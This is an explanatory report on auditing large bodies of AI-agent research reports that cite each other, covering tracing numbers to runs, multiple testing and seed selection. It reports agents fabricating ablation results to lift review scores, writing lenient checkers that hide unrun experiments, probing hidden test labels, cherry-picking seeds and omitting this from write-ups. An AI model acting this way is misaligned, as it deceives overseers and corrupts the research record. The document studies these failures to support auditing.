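# Auditing large bodies of AI-written research reports that cite each other

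## How teams of AI agents come to write large bodies of reports that cite each other

An AI agent is a language model that works through many steps with tools such as code, search and files. An agent team is several agents that divide research work and share files or messages, with or without one agent coordinating the others. The team can pick a question, run an experiment, write up the result and start on the next question without a person stepping in. If the team stores its reports where its agents can read them, the collection becomes a report corpus, and later reports begin to cite earlier ones. A citation from one report in the corpus to another is an internal citation. Over the weeks, the agents may also name patterns they think they see and write reports that merge many findings into a general theory.

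Auditing these reports means finding out which claims have evidence behind them, and how much. This has a lot in common with judging any scientific literature, but a few models wrote all the reports within weeks, and quite possibly no person read report 50 before an agent cited it in report 51.

### How agents share what they find

Research systems differ in how much freedom they give their agents. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*, distinguish single-agent pipelines, workflows in which several agents follow predetermined steps, and fully decentralised systems. Any of these designs can produce a body of reports that cite each other, as long as there is a shared store of reports and the agents consult it.

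Agents look up earlier reports in a step called retrieval. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) describes an early retrieval system, a preprint server for agents. A small language model converts every stored paper and search query into a list of numbers that represents its content. The server then returns the papers whose lists are closest to the query's by cosine similarity, a measure of how nearly two lists point in the same direction. The ranking doesn't depend on whether a paper is right, so a paper with an invented result can rank as high as a sound one on the same subject.

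Search is not the only way to share. At Anthropic in 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, compared a database that agents query by keyword, a remote search service built for agents, and a full copy of all findings in each agent's own workspace. The full copy worked best, because agents browsing it came across findings they would not have known to search for. (The comparison comes from development logs, not from a full-scale test.)

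A model can take in only so much text at once, and a long-running agent eventually fills its context, the working record of what it has read and done. The usual remedy is context compaction, in which the agent writes a short summary of the record and continues from that. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) set the limit at around 300,000 tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word) for Station, their simulated research community of six agents. Details left out of the summary survive only in stored files, and the agent has to know they exist to look for them.

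### One finding, from run to framework

The running example is an invented corpus, with made-up numbers and laws. Eight agents spend a month studying how small language models lose old skills when they train on new ones, and write 200 reports. Each report cites about five earlier ones, which makes just under 1,000 internal citations. The reports contain 12 coined laws, which are regularities that the agents name and present as general. The last report combines these laws into a framework, a synthesis presented as explaining many findings with a few principles.

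Early in the month, one agent trains a small model on a new task and repeats the training data four times. The model's accuracy on an old task falls from 81% to 74%. One execution of an experiment, with its settings and recorded output, is called a run, and the code, logs, data and result files it leaves are its artifacts. The agent writes up this run as report 17 but omits two earlier runs in which accuracy hardly changed, so those appear only in the logs. Human authors also omit results. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes publication in general as compressing a branching process into a linear story and discarding most of what the researchers learned.

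A week later, a second agent is preparing report 58, on learning rates. It retrieves report 17, reads the abstract and cites it as background for the statement that repeating data causes forgetting. Report 58 doesn't test that statement again. When the second agent's context fills up, its summary keeps only the line "repetition causes forgetting (reports 17, 58)", which cites two reports for a result that came from one run.

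A third agent uses the line in a synthesis report, which is built mainly from other reports rather than new observations, and names the pattern the Repetition Law. The final framework includes the Repetition Law as one of its principles. Each step is ordinary research writing, but someone who reads only the framework cannot tell that the drop appeared in one model on one task, or that two other runs did not show it. They can find this out only if the agents kept the links that make up the claim's provenance, which is the recorded path from the claim back to the run or outside source that supports it.

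Station is the closest published counterpart. Its agents submit papers to an archive, and a reviewer agent decides which ones to accept. To start a research project, an agent must submit a proposal that cites at least five archive papers, if the archive has that many. An ordinary agent stays for at most 150 of a session's 300 rounds, so agents in the later rounds read papers by agents that have already left. At the end, a separate agent built on GPT-5.5 merges the findings into one report of about 8,000 words.

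### What accumulation has gained

Teams build shared stores of reports because they help, and some of the evidence for this is good. Schmidgall and Moor asked a team of agents running on OpenAI's o3-mini to use better prompting to raise the accuracy of a cheaper model, gpt-4o mini, on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems with known answers. Before writing each paper, the agents read five earlier agent papers and five papers from an ordinary preprint server. The best accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.2% over 40 papers. When the agents had no access to earlier agent papers, accuracy levelled off at 73.4% and 73.8% after about the tenth paper. Three agent laboratories working in parallel and reading each other's papers reached 79.8% over 120 papers.

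Those figures come from a handful of repetitions with two models that far stronger ones have since replaced. The winning prompt method also generalized less well than the headline figure suggests. Across five models and four benchmarks, it improved accuracy by an average of 3.3% in relative terms, and on one benchmark of graduate-level science questions the average fell slightly. Still, comparing results with and without earlier papers is the right test, and later work with stronger models points the same way. *CORAL* (2026) describes agents that keep notes and reusable skills while searching for better programs. With Claude Opus 4.6, switching off the notes and skills worsened the results on all three test tasks; on one of them, the best program needed 1,601 processor cycles instead of 1,350. *AutoScientists* (2026) gives a reason for this. Agents that could not see each other's files found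 separate improvements that did not fit together, and the group had no way to combine them.

Wen and colleagues ran a larger team on the AI safety problem of training a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker model. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in separate sandboxes, posted findings to a forum and uploaded their code to a common store. A remote server graded them by the "performance gap recovered", which is the strong model's improvement over its weak teacher divided by the improvement it would have made with correct labels. A score of 0 means no improvement over the teacher, and 1 means the strong model did as well as it would have with correct labels. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

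It is hard to say how much of that came from sharing, because Wen and colleagues report no comparison with agents that didn't share. They compared different ways of sharing, and also found that it helped a good deal to start each agent from a different research direction. The results were weaker outside the setting that produced them. The researchers tried two methods on maths and coding data; one worked on both, and the other failed on coding. A trial of one leading method on Anthropic's production systems, with Claude Sonnet 4, gained half a point, which was within the noise.

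AgentRxiv and the Anthropic team both had an outside score, which most research lacks. AgentRxiv's agents were tested on MATH-500, which has an answer key, and Anthropic's grading server held the true labels. With such a score, an agent that builds on a false report tends to see no gain, and it can drop the idea without learning which report was wrong. Scores can therefore rise even when the store contains many bad reports. Schmidgall and Moor found papers whose results did not match the experiments, and people checked the code and output behind each accuracy figure before it was reported. Agents can also game the score. Some of Anthropic's agents tried many random seeds and kept the model that happened to score best, and others worked out hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching how the grade changed.

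The Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE), at the University of Zurich's Social Catalyst Lab, has AI agents write complete economics papers on the effects of public policies, using public data. According to Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, Claude Opus 4.6 does the planning, analysis and drafting, and 11 models from seven providers rank ideas, review drafts and audit code. Economics has no answer key for grading the papers, so the project instead enters them in a tournament against articles from leading journals. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite serves as the judge model (a language model that grades other models' work) and compares two papers at a time. According to *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026), it compares them on identification strategy (how a paper separates cause from coincidence), novelty, policy relevance, execution and scope.

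Zampa (2026) reports in *Following the Crowd* that the project had produced 1,000 papers by 13 April 2026. The agents' papers had a mean Elo rating of 1263, compared with 1743 for the 41 human papers. If the ratings follow the usual chess scale, the human paper would win about 94 of 100 pairings. Zampa also found that agent papers did better on topics in crowded parts of the economics literature, by about 45 Elo points for each standard deviation of crowding. Perhaps agents write better papers on familiar topics, or perhaps the judge model gives higher ratings to papers that look familiar. Zampa leans towards the first explanation because the human papers showed no clear pattern, but 41 papers is a small sample. The rating measures how a paper fares with one judge model, so a high rating does not establish that the estimated effect of a policy is correct. APE does scan code for fabricated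 data and test whether results replicate, and it penalises papers that fail. Its papers start from public data rather than from one another, so APE is more an example of high volume than of papers that cite each other.

In Station, agents' reports cite each other and are not scored. Du and Chung gave six agents (three on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5) the research questions of three recent machine-learning papers, withheld the findings and switched off web access. On average, the final reports contained 62.7% of the withheld findings, compared with 15.4% for a rival system, Codex Multiagent-v2. This is impressive, but an auditor also needs to know how many of the other claims in the archive were false, which the percentage doesn't measure. A hint about the agents' other work comes from an author of one of the three original papers, who rated 24 agent proposals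 that went beyond that paper's findings and gave three quarters of them a 1 or a 2 out of 5 because they dwelt on minor details.

### Why volume changes the problem

The cost of writing reports has fallen much faster than the cost of checking them. Schmidgall and Moor put the average cost of an AgentRxiv paper at $3.11, though their totals for the parallel laboratories, $279.60 for 120 papers, work out to $2.33 each. At either price, the 200 invented reports would cost between $400 and $700.

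The best estimate of how long checking takes comes from *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026). The two researchers, at Purdue University, told groups of agents, running mostly on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to make progress in several fields and not to stop. They paid $800 a month for subscriptions and supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks they had 1,699 pages, containing material for 45 papers (22 of them complete drafts) and 8 proposed programmes of laboratory experiments. They estimated that one person would need about 160 working days to review everything fully, at three days per item, and thought three days was more likely too short than too long. At the same rate, one person would need 600 working days, well over two years, to review the invented corpus, which represents one month of output.

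Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part of the output they had checked, and agents caught the serious mistakes that did come to light. In one case, agents had reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark optimisation problems. Other agents later audited the work and found that the checking program had accepted invalid steps. The agents withdrew the claim and rechecked the old records, which supported 188 of the bounds. A new round of computation then certified 203. None of the original bounds turned out to be false, although some of their justifications had failed.

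If the same thing happens in a corpus with internal citations, other reports may have quoted the figure of 269, argued from it or used it to formulate a law by the time of the audit. Correcting the first report doesn't correct them. This is the second way in which volume matters. Agents treat earlier reports as literature, and readers of literature normally assume that the author checked the work and that a reviewer checked it again. That assumption fails when nobody has had time to check a report even once, but a citation to that report looks the same as a citation to one that was checked.

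Eight agents are also less independent than eight separate laboratories would be. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a software project in which 18 of 30 agents, all on the same model, gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, Anthropic divided the facts about a decision among four agents. The facts they all had pointed to the wrong option, and the decisive facts were each given to only one agent. Groups built on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups built on the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. In the invented corpus, the agent that remembers the two runs in which no forgetting occurred is likewise the only one holding a decisive fact, and there is a fair chance that its evidence never reaches the framework.

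### How far the evidence reaches

Researchers have studied single agent-written papers fairly closely. For example, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) followed two papers through their logs and found five cases in which subordinate agents misreported results, all of which the coordinating agent caught. Researchers have also studied short chains of agents, in work such as *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which traced errors as they passed from one agent to the next during the production of a single report.

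There is less evidence about shared stores, and not all of it suggests serious harm. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5 agents worked through 60 set-ups twice, once reading a shared memory in each round and once without reading it. When they read the memory, they proposed 8.3 beliefs per set-up instead of 2.2, and they declared that 189 of these proposals relied on something already in the store. The number of false beliefs that entered the store barely changed, at 28 with reading and 27 without. Reading the store therefore increased the number of claims that depended on other claims without a similar increase in false ones, but the test covered only a few rounds and included no laws or frameworks built on those claims.

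No published study seems to have followed a self-citing corpus from its first run to its final framework and counted the errors at each stage. Claims about what happens over 200 reports are therefore inferred from single papers and short chains. Errors might accumulate faster than the short tests suggest, or later agents might catch more of them. The raw material for such a study is already public, since Du and Chung have released their agents' full dialogues and Gusev and Bernal Neira have released their whole unedited corpus.

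## Trace every reported number to the run that produced it

Laws and frameworks depend on findings, and most findings depend on numbers, so an audit can start with a single number. Suppose report 23 in the invented corpus tests replay, a remedy for forgetting that mixes examples of the old task into the new training data. According to the report, the agent mixed in 10% of old examples, the model then scored 84.2% on the old task's test set, and a repeat with a different random seed gave a similar result.

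This passage could be wrong in four ways. The agent may have invented the 84.2%, in which case no run produced it (fabrication). It may have copied a real value from the wrong run, metric or data set (misattribution). The value may be right but the description of the work wrong, for instance if the agent actually mixed in 20% of old examples (misdescription). Or the agent may never have repeated the run with a different seed (unperformed work).

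All four problems look the same on the page, but they need different repairs. An auditor can correct a misattributed number from the files in minutes and fix a misdescription by rewriting a sentence, but if the work was never done, someone has to run the experiment. Fabrication is worse because it also gives reason to doubt the agent's other reports.

An incorrect description of an experiment is easy to miss when the numbers beside it are right. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) records a case in which Claude Fable 5, while helping to prepare the paper, drew accurate tables from the result files but, in the same replies, misstated the purpose of one of the study's scripts and based a criticism on a design it had not checked. The author noticed the problem because the model's account of the experiment was inconsistent, and then checked the source documents.

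### What went wrong in 135 papers

The best evidence on how often these errors occur comes from *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, supplied 15 open problems that follow on from published or forthcoming papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, and set out the conditions a good follow-up paper would have to meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 papers with code and logs. Four agents ran on Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5), two on OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra), and three on the open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. All nine agents had internet access and no time limit.

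A judge model, also GPT-6 Astra, graded every submission four times on three conditions, assessing each condition separately. Integrity means that the results trace to the logs and the paper describes the code that actually ran. Completeness means that the required files are present, and sufficiency means that the result meets the scientist's own standard for being worthwhile. A submission had to pass every item under all three conditions, and none of the 135 did. Only 21 passed on integrity, and they came from three agents: 11 from GPT-6 Astra, 6 from GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 from Claude Opus 5.5. One submission was complete, and none met the scientist's standard.

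This grading is harsh, since a paper fails if it misses a single item. When Lee and colleagues lowered the pass mark to 90% of the items, GPT-6 Astra passed integrity on 13 of its 15 papers, and two other agents passed on 9 each. The remaining six agents still passed on none, so the strict pass mark doesn't explain their results.

The failures fall into overlapping categories. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not completed. Only two presented hard-coded values as computed results.

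A passing check can hide missing work. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a completion checker that took its list of experiments from that script, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned runs had never started. In another case, Claude Opus 4.8 needed results for four benchmarks on two hardware layouts, but it checked for results from only one layout and recorded a pass for both. Lee and colleagues read the working records of 64 submissions and found lenient self-checking of this sort in 58. An auditor has to compare the finished runs with the original plan, because a list that the agent built later may have the same gap as the work.

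### How far the verdicts depend on the judge

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, reviewed all 540 of these judgments, four for each paper, item by item. Items that compare the paper with the code failed 52% of the time, and items on whether numbers can be traced failed 38%. Items meant to catch overt cheating, such as hard-coded values or outside code, failed about 1% of the time. The judge noted papers that reported 400 passes over the training data when the logs showed 320, or ten random seeds when the agent ran nine.

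A second judge, Claude Opus 5.5 working in Claude Code, then regraded 30 of the submissions with the same instructions, rubric and grading program as the official judge. The official judge had passed 6 of the 30 on integrity and the second judge passed 12, and the two agreed on 22. Both ranked the three groups of agents in the same order, with OpenAI's cleanest, then Anthropic's, then the open-weight ones. The second judge was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, which might suggest that it favours its own family, but a difference of that size could easily be chance in a sample this small. The judges also ran in different software with different access to files, so the differences in their grades may not be due only to the model.

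Nobody settled which judge was right on the disputed items. Lee and colleagues had scientists assess some of the papers, and the rubric-based grading matched the scientists' judgments every time on whether a paper had met its research direction. But they did not ask the scientists whether the numbers matched the logs. The count of 114 failures therefore comes from one strict judge, and a team that uses a judge model on its own corpus should expect the pass rate to change considerably if it switches judges. The kinds of failure are better established than the rate, because an auditor can confirm them directly in the logs.

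### Real numbers in the wrong place

An integrity verdict on a whole paper doesn't show whether a bad number was invented or misplaced. To find out, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers by hand from 18 of the submissions. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, they traced 158 to a result for the quantity the paper described. For 47, the value appeared in the agent's files only as something else, and for 6 they found no source. After weighting for how they had drawn the sample, 81% of the unsupported numbers were in the files but had the wrong source.

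Many of the mix-ups are recognisable. One paper credited its proposed method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the unconstrained baseline. Another gave a standard deviation from a different experiment as the method's error. Others reported a single seed's result as an average over three seeds.

The headline figure of 81% probably overstates the share of misattribution, because the agents' files contain so many numbers that almost any value turns up somewhere. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues shifted reported values slightly, so that they were certainly wrong, 88% still matched an entry. An invented number would therefore usually have a match too, and could be labelled "wrong source". In one case with that label, a paper gave an overhead multiplier of 1.57, but the value occurred in the files only as a timing of 1.57 seconds, and the agent probably did not take it from there. The recognisable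 mix-ups are still good evidence that misattribution is common. The six numbers without a source may not be fabricated, since an agent can compute a value and fail to save it.

Searching the files for a reported number is therefore almost useless to an auditor. In the two labelled samples, between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers (those with the wrong source or no source) passed this test.

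### Matching the context as well as the value

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that looks for the right result as well as the right value. It uses no language model, so it gives the same answer every time. It extracts every number in the paper that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, along with the surrounding words or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption. It then indexes the numbers in the agent's result files and logs, with the file path and labels attached to each. The paper, the code and the agent's notes don't count as evidence. An auditor of a corpus should also exclude earlier reports, so that a number in report 17 doesn't count as evidence for the same number in report 58.

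For each reported number, the checker collects the entries that round to the same value and drops those from bulk data. It scores the rest by how many words they share with the claim. If C is the set of words around the claim and E the set attached to the entry, the score is

|C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

The numerator counts the shared words, and the denominator lowers the score of long, generic labels that overlap with almost everything. The best entry must score at least 0.12.

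The last step guards against coincidental matches. The checker makes up to ten decoys, which are copies of the claim with the number moved up or down by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in the last decimal place. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker runs the same search on each decoy and certifies the original number only if it does better than all of them. If a decoy does just as well, the words around the number fit several neighbouring results rather than one.

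One paper in the study reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits, and the best match was 0.87487, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits". The match scored 0.38 and no decoy scored close to that, so the checker certified it. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best of these was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify it. The human labels matched the checker's decision in both cases.

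Across all the labelled data, the checker certified 85 numbers, of which the annotators had traced 78, a precision of 92% (95% interval 84% to 97%). On submissions that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had set aside until the rules were fixed, it was right on 27 of 29. However, it certified only about 23% of the numbers. Most of the numbers it left uncertified were traceable (57% in the set-aside sample and 72% in the earlier one, after weighting). Often the checker missed them because the sentence contained several numbers and the word overlap was slightly too low, or because a log line with a vague label scored higher than the correct entry. A missing certificate is therefore a reason to look further, but it is not evidence of an error.

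A language model can help with the numbers the checker can't certify. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same context and candidate entries as the annotators, recognised nearly all the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 47 numbers that had the wrong source. When the model and the checker both accepted a number, they were right 51 times out of 52. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify what it can and using a model to sort the remainder for human review.

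Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker on 99 complete submissions, which contained 14,577 numbers. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other agents. Claude Opus 5.5 was in the low group at 14%, although the official judge had rated its integrity almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's. The judge considered only two or three number-tracing questions per paper. They hypothesize that Opus 5.5 reports its headline numbers more carefully than its other numbers. If so, this matters for a corpus because later reports can cite a minor number as easily as a headline one.

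These submissions average about 147 numbers each. At that rate, the 200 reports of the invented corpus would contain about 29,000. The checker would certify fewer than 7,000 and leave more than 22,000 for other methods. Around 500 of the certified numbers would still be wrong. No one will trace all the remaining numbers by hand afterwards, which is a strong reason for agents to record the source of each number as they write it.

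### An accuracy of 84.2% from the wrong split

Researchers usually divide their data into a training split, a validation split for choosing between versions of a model, and a test split for the final measurement. Suppose the files behind report 23 contain two accuracies for the old task after replay, 0.8417 on the validation split and 0.7931 on the test split, and the agent reported the first as a test accuracy of 84.2%.

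The mistake changes the finding. In report 17, accuracy on the old task fell from 81% to 74% without replay. The correct accuracy with replay is 79.3%, which means replay prevents most of the forgetting. The incorrect figure, 84.2%, makes it appear that replay improves accuracy on the old task beyond the original 81%, and another agent could easily present that as a general law.

A search for the value finds 0.8417 and accepts the claim, and the checker would probably accept it too. In simplified form, the words around the claim are "replay", "old", "task", "test" and "accuracy", and the words attached to the entry are the same except for "validation" in place of "test". Four shared words out of six distinct ones give a score of 4 / (√6 × √5), or about 0.73, far above the threshold of 0.12. Every decoy would score lower unless another run happened to have a validation accuracy close to 84.2%.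 Counting shared words works well when the wrong entry comes from a different part of the study, but here the wrong entry differs from the claim by only one word.

A record that states the split explicitly would have exposed the error. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose giving each claim its own identifier and a link to its evidence. The link gives the exact place in the files, the value found there and the result of a check, including the checker's version. *Paper Pilot* (2026) lists what to record about the run: the code version, a hash of the data (a short code that changes if the data change), the random seed, the software environment, the logs and the outputs. For report 23, the record would look like this.

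| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Report 23, results: old-task test accuracy with replay is 84.2% |
| Quantity stated | Accuracy; old task; test split; one run |
| Run | Run 412, with code version, data hash, seed and environment |
| Place in the files | metrics.json, field old_task/validation/accuracy |
| Value found | 0.8417 |
| Value check | Pass: rounds to 84.2% |
| Split check | Fail: claim states test, field holds validation |
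| Verdict | Contradicted; the test field holds 0.7931 |

The agent cannot easily pass by pointing to another field. If it gives the location of the test accuracy, the split check passes but the value check fails. The error goes undetected only if the files are mislabeled, or if the agent enters "validation" as the quantity stated while the sentence in the report still says "test". To catch the second case, a person or another model has to compare the entry with the sentence.

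Yin and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a draft has 87.4 and the metrics file has 84.7. They also want every claim in a final report to have a link to evidence, a failed check or an explicit "unsupported" label, and they want old verdicts to stay in the log when new ones replace them. They have proposed this design but have not yet measured how many errors it catches or how much work it adds.

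Many teams already use experiment trackers, which log the settings and results of each run. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that trackers don't force anyone to compare these logs with the written account. The record above is mainly a way to force that comparison. Other reports that quote the number can also refer to the record. When report 58 quotes the accuracy from report 23, it should include the identifier of run 412 with the citation, so that a correction to the run's record reaches both reports.

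Misdescription and unperformed work need their own entries, because a number can pass every check above while the text around it is wrong. The auditor should take the share of old examples from run 412's configuration file and look for a run number for the claimed repeat. If the repeat has none, the auditor has found unperformed work without reading any code.

### Errors that enter during revision

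A draft can become less accurate as an agent revises it. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) describe this happening in a system they built to extend published machine-learning papers. Its coding agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, which much stronger models have since replaced. AI reviewers commented on each draft, and the writing agent then revised it. When a reviewer asked for more thorough ablation studies, which are experiments that remove or change one part of a method to see whether it matters, the agent often made up the studies and their results, and the review scores went up.

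Miyai and colleagues told the agent in capital letters not to invent data or results, but this was not enough. Giving the agent a structured summary of every experiment's settings and outcomes helped more, because it then had real results to draw on. Converting the ablation results into tables automatically also cut copying errors considerably. Even so, two of the three papers they selected for release described side experiments that had never taken place. These descriptions were in the analysis sections, which readers are less likely to check than the main results.

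The agent also misinterpreted results. When the new method did better in a table, the agent gave a plausible reason that no experiment had tested, and it described figures as showing larger benefits than they did. Tracing numbers won't expose these errors, because the numbers themselves may be correct. An auditor can still ask which run tested an explanation, and mark it as conjecture if none did. In report 23, for example, the claim that "replay works because it protects old features" would need a run that measured those features.

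Newer models seem to invent less. In *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026), agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 revised papers for four rounds with access to the raw results. When asked for more analysis, they mostly computed new numbers from the data. Two models independently checked a random sample of 300 numbers that the agents had added or changed against the data, and agreed that 13 were wrong, or about 4%. The errors were typically small slips, such as reporting 48 successes in 200 attempts as 48 percentage points instead of 24.

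That is far below the rate in the papers from *Into the Unknown*, where roughly three in ten numbers in the set-aside sample lacked support, but the two figures measure different things. Nguyen and Bagci's agents started from finished experiments and only had to write about them. Their auditors also accepted any number they could recompute, whereas Alfaqeeh and colleagues accepted only numbers they found as stored results. Having agents run experiments for hours and then write them up is closer to the situation in a research team.

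Nguyen and Bagci address this by having the agent write a recipe, a few lines of code that recompute each number from the raw data. A program reruns the recipe and compares the result with the text. This caught 12 of the 13 errors, while a search for stored values caught 1. Both methods also flagged a little over a tenth of the correct numbers, so a flagged number still needs checking.

The check helped much more when it ran automatically than when it was optional. Nguyen and Bagci planted up to six errors in each of 24 papers and asked Sonnet 5.5 to revise them. With no check, an average of 3.1 errors per paper remained. When the agent could choose whether to run the check, 3.0 remained. When the check ran automatically after every edit and reported the correct value, no errors remained, even when the agent was told to keep the paper's results looking good. A review score can't replace the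 check, because AI reviewers usually quoted the wrong numbers and lowered their scores by less than 3.5 points out of 100.

Like the checker, a recipe can confirm a number that measures the wrong thing. In one paper, an agent reported 14 data series where there were 12 because its recipe counted two variants as separate series, and the number passed. Likewise, a recipe that read the validation accuracy would return 84.2% for report 23. Nguyen and Bagci require a one-line description of what each recipe computes, and the auditor has to compare that line with the sentence in the report to catch this kind of error.

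## Count the tests and independent cases behind each finding

A finding can be false even if every number in the report is accurate. In report 17, for example, an auditor can trace both accuracy figures to a real run, but the agent left out two other runs in which accuracy hardly changed. A team that tries many analyses and writes up only the successes will fill its corpus with false or exaggerated findings, and tracing the numbers won't reveal this. The auditor also needs to know how many analyses the team tried and how many independent cases support each finding.

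### How most positive reports can be wrong

Suppose a team tests 200 hypotheses, of which 20 are true, and writes a report whenever a result is statistically significant. Each test has a 30% chance of detecting an effect that exists (its power) and a 5% chance of giving a significant result when there is no effect (its false-positive rate). On average, the team will detect 6 of the 20 true effects and get 9 false positives from the 180 false hypotheses, so only 6 of its 15 reports, or 40%, will be right.

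The effect sizes in even the 6 correct reports will tend to be too large. When power is low, a true effect usually reaches significance only if chance has pushed the estimate up. At 30% power, if the estimates follow a normal distribution, the significant ones average about 1.8 times the true effect.

The share of correct reports falls further if agents analyse each hypothesis in several ways and report any significant result. With five independent analyses, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The table compares this practice with two remedies.

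| Procedure for the 200 hypotheses | True findings | False findings | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test each | 6 | 9 | 40% |
| Five independent tests each, any success reported | 16.6 | 40.7 | 29% |
| One test each, with the threshold cut to 0.05 / 200 | 0.26 | 0.045 | 85% |
| One test each, then a retest of the positives on fresh data at 80% power | 4.8 | 0.45 | 91% |

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here it removes nearly all the false findings, but also nearly all the true ones. Retesting keeps most of the true findings. A retest at 80% power needs almost four times as much data as the original test, but the team has to run only 15 retests. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows what share of agents' hypotheses is true.

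Agents that search for a result can have a false-positive rate far above 5%. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54% (Claude Opus 5.5) and 98% of the time, with GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. The request encouraged searching, so an agent testing one fixed hypothesis should do much better. The agents tried to correct for multiple testing, but the corrections didn't solve the problem because the agents had decided which analyses to count after seeing the data.

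Something similar happens in commercial work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent for running A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. In several sessions, the agent suggested removing the readings from unfavourable days. The cost of analysts' time once limited such searches, but an agent can run each extra comparison for almost nothing. If a language model also labels the data, the team can make even more attempts by changing the model or the prompt, as *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) points out.

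### The best of 20 equal runs

An agent can also select among runs of a single method. Runs that differ only in their random seed get different scores, because the seed determines random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 5 runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 20 is 1.87 above, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above.

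*SERA* (2026), a study of how to train coding agents, covers 78 experimental conditions with three seeds each. The median standard deviation was 1.2%. At that spread, the best of 20 runs would beat the average by about 2.2% with no improvement in the method. In several experiments, different seeds led to opposite conclusions about which method was best.

The error bar beside a benchmark score usually doesn't include the variation between training runs with different seeds. It reflects the variation from which questions happen to be in the test, which *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) puts at ±3.4 percentage points for its 1,000-item test. When the same recipe was retrained with other seeds, the scores varied by more than that.

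In InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI, agents exploited seed variation while knowing that it would inflate their scores. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline. Their results were measured against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Both agents struggled to make progress and began to repeat near-identical training runs. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its own at all.

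Fable 5's technique gave no improvement. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. That fell to 15% when Owen and Bye counted only the part of the method that was within the rules and compared scores after similar amounts of training time, because Sol's method was much slower. They report the two adjustments as one figure, so it isn't clear how much of the drop was due to the repeated runs. The sample is also small, with one task and two agents. Epoch AI tried newer models, but GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 appeared to know the SDPO paper from their training, so their attempts don't test the same ability.

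Choosing the best attempt is fine as long as the reported score comes from different data. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, gives agents a development score while they work and later grades them on hidden cases. Choosing the best of eight attempts by development score raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random attempt (95% interval 5.1 to 7.6). This selected better work because the attempts differed in quality. In InnovationEval, the repeated runs were nearly the same, so choosing the best one mostly selected for luck.

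### What two AI scientist systems selected

Selection can also be built into a research system, so it happens without any agent deciding to fish for a result. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems that carry out the whole research process, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults. They invented a task that neither system could have seen in training. The systems had to work out the hidden rule that decides whether a sequence of coloured shapes is acceptable.

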